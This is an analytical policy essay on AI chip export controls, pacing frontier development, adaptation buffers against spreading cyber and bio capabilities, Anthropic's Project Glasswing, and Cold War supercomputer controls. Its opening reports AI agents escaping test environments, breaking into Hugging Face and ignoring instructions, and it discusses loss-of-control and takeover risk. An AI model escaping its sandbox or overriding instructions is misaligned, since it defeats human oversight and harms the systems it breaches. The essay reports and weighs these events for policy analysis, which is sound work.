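Events in 2026 support this concern. Over the summer, OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Similar but less severe incidents happened at other companies, including Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that a group of agents more capable than OpenAI's, and just as willing to ignore instructions, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Restricting China's chips would not have prevented any of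 the incidents at American developers.

Competition gives each developer a reason to go too fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership but would all suffer from a catastrophe. A laboratory that speeds up improves its own chance of winning but bears only part of the risk it adds. In the main example, three competing laboratories reach AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, as in Gan's earlier scenario, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on the fraction of compute they use to make models more capable would extend the time to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent.

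If only one laboratory adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. The 75 per cent figure is an assumption from a scenario, and the model also assumes that safety knowledge grows steadily over time. But the case for a common limit doesn't depend on the exact numbers, as long as a faster laboratory can impose some of its risk on the others.

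The same reasoning applies between countries. According to Fudan University, an Anthropic report found that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a verified pause by leading laboratories in several countries. Both the United States and China would have to take part. The limit would need to last until researchers could reliably control the systems it covered, and nobody knows how long that will take.

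### Spending a lead on safety

Others think a lead over China helps prevent loss of control, because it gives the leader time to be careful. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that "every month of lead will matter for safety", since the greatest risks come when two sides in a close race are afraid to slow down. On this view, a frontier-relative goal also serves safety, and export controls help by lengthening the lead.

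Amodei's essays on "pacing the frontier" are the most developed recent version of this argument. Pacing means that training continues, but developers take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. With today's models, an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could, in Amodei's view, greatly reduce the risk.

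The plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, but the second requires agreements between competitors, which raise legal problems and need government support.

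In a passage that Bauschard discusses, Amodei argues that the democracies can slow down alone only as much as their lead over China allows, because a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger for the United States and the world". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) therefore wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks cooperation with China on safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei believes the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that Amodei's essay supports three bills to tighten chip controls.

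Whether the lead is long enough depends on how much time safety requires. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, which is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. In Gan's earlier scenario, the follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, but even that would cover only the lower end of Amodei's range.

Amodei's proposed waiting period would require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Chinese developers did not slow down as well, the delay would use up half or more of a seven-month lead over them. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waiting period would cause a delay of about four weeks if it remained in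 place throughout.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. American developers would continue only if China refused, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, so a better estimate of the American lead wouldn't settle the disagreement.

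Parrack thinks that comparing months understates how much the United States can spare, because its main advantage is in compute. By Parrack's estimate, a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American laboratory could match the Chinese one's research compute with less than 30 per cent of its own, even if the Chinese laboratory used all its chips for research. The rest would be available for safety work, security and customers.

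Slower development might also set the leader back less than it appears to. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that a steadier pace might have avoided some of this delay. *America First*, an essay on AI policy, speculates that slowing American models would also slow the open models developed elsewhere, which partly depend on them. In that case, the leader could slow down by a month without losing a whole month of its lead. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field.

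Many safety rules would set a country back much less than a slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by only 1 or 2 per cent, against a tenfold American advantage in compute. If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, losing 2 per cent of it means a delay of less than four days. Export controls have a far larger effect. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises the same argument as saying that export controls could move the American advantage between 1.7-fold and 30-fold.

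The argument for using up a lead therefore works well for testing and short waiting periods. It works for a slowdown of several years only if China slows too, or if the compute advantage proves as useful as Parrack expects. Parrack also warns that China could take much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing models and research, which leading laboratories are not on course to protect from a hostile state.

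### How a lead can increase the danger

A government can build up a lead that its developers never use for safety work. American laboratories compete with one another, and a company seven months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its nearest domestic rival. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each laboratory still has as much to gain from going faster.

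In Gan's model, adding laboratories makes each one race harder, so chip controls that keep Chinese developers out of contention might reduce the pressure on American ones. But without a common rule, the remaining American companies would still race, as the three in Gan's main example do.

Fear of falling behind can also make officials accept more risk. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a government might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative were defeat by a rival. They contrast this with the first atomic test, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A comfortable lead would ease that pressure on the leading country but increase it on the one behind.

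A country that falls behind could respond with force. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report on what Chinese leaders might do if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. They might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also warns that treating AI as a winner-takes-all contest raises the risk of conflict over Taiwan.

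Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control, but when discussing China he assumes that the same systems would obey whichever state built them. The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei also expects Chinese projects to risk losing control of their systems. Still, if control is the main problem, building advanced AI first protects the winner only if it already knows how to control the system.

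The risk of an attack probably depends on what the trailing country expects the leader to gain from its lead. A seven-month gap between ordinary models gives China little reason to risk a war, but the same gap could give it much more reason if AI were about to automate its own development, because each month of lead would then bring a larger advantage. The leading government can reduce the risk by aiming for a sufficient lead instead of the largest possible one, and by showing its rival what its most advanced projects are doing.

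### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence for dealing with the great powers, nonproliferation for terrorists and small pariah states, and competitiveness for the ordinary struggle for economic and military strength.

Their form of deterrence is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with spying and hidden interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally to physical attacks. Building data centres underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and still wouldn't protect them from hackers or insiders. Each state therefore has a reason not to attempt dominance, because it expects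 the attempt to fail.

MAIM is also meant to reduce the risk of losing control, because a rival would have reason to stop a reckless project whether or not its builders could control the result. It could therefore restrain the leader without a treaty. This works only if states can recognise a dangerous project in time and attack it without starting a larger war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

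Nonproliferation deals with actors that threats may not deter. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, record every transfer, inspect data centres and require chips to verify their location. Companies would protect their models from theft and block malicious use. Chip controls also support deterrence, since MAIM requires keeping large numbers of chips from reckless governments and extremist groups. In practice, the same controls could also restrict a great power, and the example of smuggling that Hendrycks and colleagues give is a facility in Singapore that sends chips to China.

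For competitiveness, they emphasise making chips in the United States more than denying them to others. Domestic factories would protect the country if a crisis cut off supplies from Taiwan. They reject a US government project to build superintelligence and gain a monopoly, because they think a lead large enough to threaten China's survival would be destabilising. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and neither side could verify that the other had stopped.

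Algorithmic progress weakens two parts of the strategy. Nonproliferation becomes harder as dangerous models need fewer chips, which was Toner's objection. Sabotage also becomes harder if a dangerous project no longer needs a large, visible data centre. Competitiveness is affected less, because a country with more chips can still run more copies of its models.

The table matches each risk to a goal and to what chip controls can do about it.

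| Risk | Fitting goal | What chip controls can contribute | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Fixed-capability, covering everyone | Delay the first release of a capable model | Recall released models or stop small specialised ones |
| Cyberattack | Fixed-capability for neglected systems, frontier-relative for well-maintained ones | Limit the number of attacks at once | Prevent the first attack or repair old software |
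| Rivalry between states | Frontier-relative | Reduce the rival's research and number of AI workers | Remove a deterrent the rival already has |
| Loss of control | A limit on every developer, including the leader | Give the leader time, or help enforce a common limit | Make the leader use that time for safety |

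## Using a lead in computing power to defend against capabilities that have spread

Chip controls can't recall a dangerous model once its weights are public, but a lead in compute may still help limit the damage. The developers with the most compute usually reach a dangerous capability first. They can warn everyone else and use their stronger models to repair weaknesses before attackers have models that can exploit them. A frontier-relative lead would then make a fixed capability less harmful by the time it spreads.

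The first large test of this idea came in cybersecurity in 2026. The leading models quickly found huge numbers of flaws in important software, but open-source maintainers have fixed only a small share of those reported to them.

### What a head start allows

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the most expensive general-purpose models. If developers test these models thoroughly, they can tell governments what smaller actors will be able to do later. Otherwise, they may learn of a danger only after the public has the model, when it is too late to prepare.

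The leader can also use its models to help defenders, for example in tools that detect and block cyberattacks planned with weaker models. If attackers' models became equally good, the leader could still run more copies of its own or run them faster.

Whether this works depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how much easier it is to attack than to defend with similar means. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that the balance varies greatly between types of warfare and probably favours the attacker in missile warfare. If attackers have a large enough advantage, defenders may fail even with more and better models.

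Defence also depends on the size of the lead, which Pilz and colleagues expect to be widest against individuals and narrower against authoritarian states or irresponsible companies, which can train models close to the frontier. Chip controls do least to stop individuals, so a strong defence would be most useful against them. But an individual can download a model that somebody else trained, so the relevant lead is the one over the best open-weight model. In cybersecurity, that lead is about half a year.

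Defenders also need permission to act. An automated defence may need access to sensitive networks and authority to respond without waiting for a person, and a system that looks for AI-driven manipulation may have to read private messages. Leading developers may have little commercial reason to build such defences, in which case governments would have to pay for them.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time available for these preparations an adaptation buffer. It starts when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when the capability is widely available:

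adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear warning

Suppose testers predict a capability three months before the release of the first model that has it, and an open-weight model matches that model six months after its release. Defenders then have nine months to prepare. If the developer instead overlooks the capability for the first two months after release, defenders have four months.

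The buffer can start earlier or end later. Developers can delay wide availability by keeping frontier models private, and Toner supports limited measures of this kind but rejects permanent nonproliferation. Chip controls could also delay it if they slow whichever developer would otherwise release an open equivalent. Based on the estimates for China, that would add between one month and a year to the buffer.

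An earlier warning requires better forecasting. Toner recommends uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task such as making a biological weapon. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Toner thought this warning was clear enough to start preparing at once. Open-weight models have since trailed closed ones by less than a year on most tests, so the time to prepare before they offer the same help may already be over.

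Many of Toner's suggestions for using the time don't involve AI. For cybersecurity, they include training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Others use frontier models, for example by building each new capability into defensive software before attackers can get it.

Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no warning period. Very fast progress could also produce several new threats at once. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

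### Points at which society can intervene

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024) find suitable defences by dividing the path to harm into five stages and looking for ways to interrupt it before each one. The table applies their scheme to a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid.

| Next stage | What would happen | What could prevent or reduce it |
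|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer trains a model able to plan the attack | Limits on training |
| Diffusion | The group gets the model | Restricted or gradual release |
| Use | The group tries to attack | Avoidance: early detection of intruders, international agreements to prosecute attackers |
| Initial harm | The attack shuts down the grid | Defence: repair of software flaws, sharing of information about threats |
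| Impact | Patients die because hospitals have no electricity | Remedy: backup power, rehearsed plans to restart the grid |

Measures at the first two stages, including chip controls, change which capabilities exist and who has them. Adaptation covers the other three stages and takes the spread of AI as given. Bernardi and colleagues compare this to the distinction in climate policy between cutting emissions and building flood defences. They think controls on relative performance may stay practical for longer than controls on a fixed level of performance.

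A society adapts by identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the ability to keep repeating this cycle. The cycle can be slow even when the danger is obvious. Effective measures against smoking came decades after most people understood the harm.

A lead in compute helps with only part of this, since it doesn't supply physical safeguards such as backup generators. It can provide better information about coming risks, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage AI companies to give defenders models more advanced than those in general circulation.

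### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It decided not to offer the model to the public. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access, through a programme of the same name, to large technology firms such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

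The model soon found flaws that people had missed for years. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The programs' maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time Anthropic announced the project.

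Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that within about a month most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, more than 10,000 in total. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned this software itself and sent reports to the maintainers. The table shows the figures from its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

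| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models, not yet confirmed | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly, without outside review, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. At their average pace since April, they would need about four more years to deal with the rest, although some reports will turn out to be trivial or duplicates.

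A critical review by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted even fewer repairs, with only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That was 15 more than in early September, while the total number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

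The comparison with total findings is unfair, because most of those 37,966 had never reached a maintainer. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that outsiders can't see the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. The low number of attacks also proves little, since attackers can't exploit a flaw that defenders have already fixed. But VulnCheck is right that flaws have been found far faster than they have been fixed, and Anthropic's own dashboard shows the same.

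### How soon other models caught up

Anthropic had expected another company to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with hacking skills similar to those of Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had nearly matched those skills within weeks. In tests by Britain's AISI, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed the attack.

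Ten attempts are too few to tell the two models apart on this test. In later results from AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in three. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower". Anthropic may therefore have kept some lead, but a much shorter one than it had expected.

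The adaptation buffer continued after GPT-5.5 arrived because OpenAI also restricted access. It put strict safeguards on the public version and gave a less restricted one only to defenders it had vetted. The buffer ends when attackers can use such a model freely, most likely through an open-weight release. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have been due in October or early November 2026, about when the dashboard showed that one in eight reported flaws had been repaired.

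Restricting a model also keeps it from many defenders. Axios relayed a report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos Preview, on national security grounds. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) nevertheless announced about 150 new member organisations. By October, Anthropic was offering security professionals three levels of access to its strongest models. A small group of users is easier to vet, but a hospital's software supplier loses part of the buffer every month it goes without access.

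### Leaks before a fix is ready

Software developers normally keep a serious flaw secret until they have a fix ready. If word leaks early, attackers can start trying to exploit the flaw before users can install a fix.

AI has made such leaks more dangerous. In an article summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Secrecy therefore protects users for less time, so developers have to write and release fixes faster. A better model can help researchers find a flaw, but it can't keep the discovery secret or install the fix on millions of servers.

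### Finishing before the buffer ends

A software flaw stops being useful to attackers only after someone has found it, someone has written a fix, and the users have installed it. Defence succeeds if

time to discover + time to fix + time to install < adaptation buffer

A lead in compute mostly shortens the first of these. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. A stronger model finds 90 of them, including all 50 that a weaker model can find. If maintainers fix all 90 in time, attackers with the weaker model find nothing. If they fix only one in eight, chosen at random, attackers can still find about 44. The maintainers would do much better to start with the flaws that public models can also find.

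Some people outside Anthropic are already finding the same flaws. VulnCheck's count of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. The jump is so sudden that it may partly reflect a change in record-keeping. But if other researchers can find a flaw before it is fixed, attackers may be able to as well.

In its May update, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix. Maintainers had by then fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so the average will probably rise as they fix the slower cases. Under the usual industry rules, the finder publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it or, if the developer fixes it before then, about 45 days after the fix. A flaw fixed near the deadline could therefore stay secret for over four months, which is most of a six-month buffer.

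Users don't always receive a fix that developers have written. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers have added to the development version of a program but not to the versions people use. These gaps used to be very hard to find but are now easy to find. An attacker can read the public fix, learn what was wrong and look for a released version that still has the flaw.

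Once a published fix reveals a flaw, the defender's lead in discovery no longer helps. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, has already turned Firefox fixes into attacks cheaply. Systems remain exposed until the fix is installed, which may take days for a browser that updates itself and years for a power station's control system.

### Why biology is harder

Software gives defenders an unusual advantage, because one person can write a fix and millions of machines can copy it almost for free. Nobody can update human immune systems that way. A new vaccine or drug has to pass safety tests before companies manufacture it and health workers give it to people one at a time.

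Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design. The attacker can use any agent that works, and the defender must then find a treatment for that particular agent in time to save the people exposed to it. A larger lead in compute might speed up the search for a treatment, but not the trials or manufacturing.

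Defenders can avoid part of this problem by preparing before they know which pathogen to expect. Toner suggests antivirals that work against many viruses, factories that can quickly increase vaccine production, stocks of protective equipment and better monitoring for outbreaks. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can also screen orders for dangerous sequences. Pilz and colleagues point out that such screening, along with controls on laboratory equipment, could stop an attacker who already has the necessary knowledge.

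Most of these measures take years to build, and frontier models are useful for only some of them. The leader's main contribution in biology may therefore be an early and credible warning, while in software the leader can also do much of the defensive work.

### Whether institutions are the real limit

Events in 2026 support the objection that institutions limit defence more than computing power does. Bernardi and colleagues had warned that AI might create problems faster than organisations could respond. Anthropic said in its May update that the bottleneck was the human capacity to check, report and fix flaws, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

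pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, describes what this is like for one of them. The author maintains radare2, a tool for analysing programs with over a million lines of code, mostly alone and as a hobby. In October Anthropic's free scanner sent 372 reports in a single email, and pancake spotted no false alarms among them. The project's own rules call for fixing any known flaw within 24 hours. By pancake's account, Mozilla had needed over 100 developers and about two months to deal with its 271. More compute would have found pancake more flaws but no more time to fix them.

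AI can repair flaws as well as find them. Gooding (2026) explains in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* that the scanner proposes a fix with each report. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to Anthropic's May update. They worked faster than open-source projects largely because they were repairing their own code. Money can help too, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces a $35 million fund for open-source security.

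Automatic repairs still leave people a lot of work. Górny (2026), in *The next circle of security hell*, writes that maintainers have to judge how important each report is, whether the proposed fix works and whether it breaks anything else. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. They rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

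The reply is therefore convincing for a company that has its own engineers and controls its own updates. It is much weaker for volunteer maintainers, and for hospitals or power stations that can't easily interrupt service to install a fix. For them, a wider lead in compute would mainly lengthen a list of known flaws that is already too long. A government would probably gain more from the buffer by paying maintainers and replacing old equipment.

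## An earlier case: US export controls on high-performance computers

The United States has restricted computing power for both goals before. From the start of the Cold War until the 2000s, it limited sales of fast computers to the Soviet Union, China and other countries. Officials wanted to prevent those countries from doing certain weapons work and to keep them behind the United States. But ordinary computers kept exceeding the limits, and between 1991 and 2002 the government raised the limits almost a thousandfold.

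### Computer controls in the Cold War

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep advanced technology from the Eastern Bloc. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that CoCom's members kept a common list of restricted goods and could block each other's exports. Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country.

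Officials gave up controlling exports of cheap computers first. Factories around the world made personal computers by the million, and dealers sold them through too many channels to track, so from January 1985 exporters could freely ship models such as the IBM PC-XT. The fastest computers were much easier to control because the only suppliers of serious concern were American and Japanese companies. In 1984 the US and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate exports of about ten named models.

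In *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford study for the US government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart judged that these controls had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations". They knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a Western high-performance computer. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* agrees that CoCom largely worked, but adds that American policymakers constantly complained about enforcement. The United States was the only one of CoCom's 17 members to control buyers' resale of goods to other countries.

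The White House justified the controls by naming specific uses, including nuclear weapons, missiles, codebreaking and anti-submarine warfare. Keeping a rival from such uses is a fixed-capability goal. Other supporters cared more about the lead itself. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* argued that a Western advantage was not enough, because the length of the lead mattered. The two goals rarely conflicted during the Cold War, since weapons designers usually wanted the fastest machines in existence.

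### Limits that rose with the market

In 1991 the United States and Japan replaced their list of named models with a speed threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, this measure adjusts a processor's speed for the length of the numbers it handles. Many foreign buyers of computers above the threshold had to accept safeguards, such as round-the-clock surveillance or software that recorded how they used the machines.

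The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) then sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy computers of any speed without a licence, while a second tier, which included South Korea and Poland, needed a licence for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. China, Russia and India were in the third tier, with lower limits. The United States continued to deny computer technology to the fourth tier, which consisted of countries it accused of supporting terrorism.

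The table shows the third-tier limits from 1996 onwards. The figures come from Goodman and colleagues, McLoughlin and Fergusson, and the bureau's own rules, including *Computers* (1994) and *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000).

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Requirement above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Supercomputer safeguards |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Supercomputer safeguards |
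| January 1996 | 7,000 (military buyers: 2,000) | Export licence |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (military buyers: 6,500) | Export licence |
| February 2000 | 20,000 (civilian buyers) | Export licence |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Export licence |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Export licence |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Export licence |

The requirement changed in 1996, so the first and last figures are only roughly comparable. On average, the limit almost doubled every year, but it did not rise for three and a half years after January 1996 and then rose five times in two and a half years. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so an ordinary office machine could exceed the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China.

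Officials increasingly chose limits based on what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, and they set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched the rating of a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

### When a limit makes sense

Goodman and colleagues proposed a test for whether any limit was worth having. Some important military uses must need a fast computer, and a country of concern must have the scientists and armed forces to exploit it. Governments must also be able to control the machines. For a country that has the necessary skills, the limit has to satisfy:

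most computing power that officials can't control < limit < least computing power that a protected military use needs

The left side is either the fastest computer that officials can't keep track of or the best one the restricted country already has, whichever is faster. A limit below that burdens exporters without denying the country anything. The right side is the least demanding important use that is still out of reach. If every important use can run on uncontrollable computers, no limit passes the test.

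Deciding which computers are uncontrollable takes some judgement. A model is hard to control if it is small, independent dealers sell it in large numbers, and customers can add processors themselves. Makers of workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used, often sold 70 to 90 per cent of a model's lifetime total in its first two years. Goodman and colleagues therefore treated such models as uncontrollable two years after their introduction.

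In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues estimated that the most powerful uncontrollable computers performed at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Some research uses, including the design of underwater sound sensors, needed at least about 7,000, and some military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting for a battlefield, needed at least about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore passed the test at the time, but they expected uncontrollable computers to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade.

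The 1996 rule followed similar reasoning. The Bureau of Export Administration set the limit for civilian buyers in the third tier at 7,000 MTOPS because it expected computers up to that level to become widely available within two years. It set the limit for all buyers in the second tier at 10,000 MTOPS because it found many strategic uses at that level and above.

Over time, faster ordinary computers raise the left side of the test, while better algorithms lower the right side by reducing the computing power that a given use needs. For example, engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, nearly five times the 1991 limit but well below the 1994 one. Faster computers and better algorithms also defeat a fixed-capability goal for AI.

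New and more demanding uses also appear as the fastest computers improve, so a government can keep passing the test by raising the limit and protecting different uses. Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least once a year for this reason. But they concluded that officials could no longer control the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon. Computer controls could still hinder more advanced designs, though a country would also need nuclear test data to make full use of a fast computer.

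### Clusters of ordinary machines

An export limit on single computers does little if a buyer can connect many small ones. Goodman and colleagues gave clusters limited attention in their calculation, but they estimated that about two-thirds of the military research and development programmes they examined could run adequately on networks of computers whose export could not be controlled. The rest included calculations whose parts constantly exchange data, which slow links between machines would delay. Clusters were also too large to fit in many aircraft and vehicles.

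India had already shown that a restricted country could build its own high-performance computers. Its engineers, frustrated by the price of foreign supercomputers and the conditions attached to them, combined 64 commercially available processors to build the Param 8600 in 1992. By 1995 there were more than 30 Param systems in India and five other countries, including Russia.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Export Controls* (2000) that the system was "ineffective". Builders had already made clusters from readily available parts with ratings of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for China and Russia. The fastest mass-market processor of August 2000 was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so about 20 of them would reach 70,000 MTOPS if their ratings were simply added.

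Adding up the MTOPS ratings of a cluster's machines exaggerates what the cluster can do, because MTOPS ignores delays in moving data between machines and between memory and processor. Experts at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster is harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, its owners have to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. But Los Alamos said that China and India had people with the skills to build such systems, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in a study that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

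The Defense Science Board and the think tank CSIS joined GAO in calling for the government to stop basing controls on MTOPS. In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending all controls on high-performance computers, but a 1998 law required the government to keep them. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, adopted a new speed measure in 2005. Critics of such a change said it would only replace one measure of speed with another.

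### From denying uses to the "sliding scale"

By 2000 the controls officially had both goals. GAO said their security aims were to maintain a military advantage over potential adversaries and to prevent the spread of technology for weapons of mass destruction. But a limit that officials set just above the mass market can't prevent any particular use for long. At most, it delays a country's access to the newest machines.

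Officials had also stopped linking each increase in the limit to the military uses it would allow. The law required the president to report to Congress every potential military use of the newly available computers. GAO found that the August 2000 report listed 22 uses, whereas researchers had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 ran on machines between the old civilian limit of 20,000 and the new one. Some of them might have worked on slower machines, but officials hadn't determined which increases would matter. GAO's *Export Controls* (August 2002) found that the justification for the limit of 190,000 also focused on availability.

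The idea of letting limits rise with technology was already familiar. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them to advances in performance. American officials later called a policy of staying only a few generations ahead a "sliding scale." Jake Sullivan rejected that policy in 2022.

The practice was most explicit for chipmaking equipment. In *Export Controls* (April 2002), GAO reported that licensing officials tried to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the most advanced chip factories, which was a frontier-relative goal. The regulations never mentioned this goal, and the Commerce, Defense and State Departments denied that it was their policy. But a senior export official had described the practice to GAO, and the Commerce Department's comments acknowledged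 that it applied to certain exports.

The lag was already shorter than that. China had been seven to ten years behind the United States in 1986 and was two years or less behind by 2002. It obtained foreign equipment and investment, and the United States approved most applications to sell it chipmaking equipment and materials. No other member of the Wassenaar Arrangement considered these purchases a cause for concern. The arrangement also didn't let members veto each other's sales, whereas CoCom had. The failure is therefore stronger evidence about weak, uncoordinated controls than about whether a strict control could have preserved the lag.

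### What carries over to AI chips

The US limit on AI chips applies to each chip separately, so it has the same gap that GAO found in 2000. But AI developers need far more chips than the cluster builders of the 1990s did. In 2000, a university could exceed the computer export limit with a room full of personal computers. Matching the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, each with a TPP of about 15,800, would take about 330,000 chips rated just below the chip limit of 4,800, and more to make up for slower communication between them.

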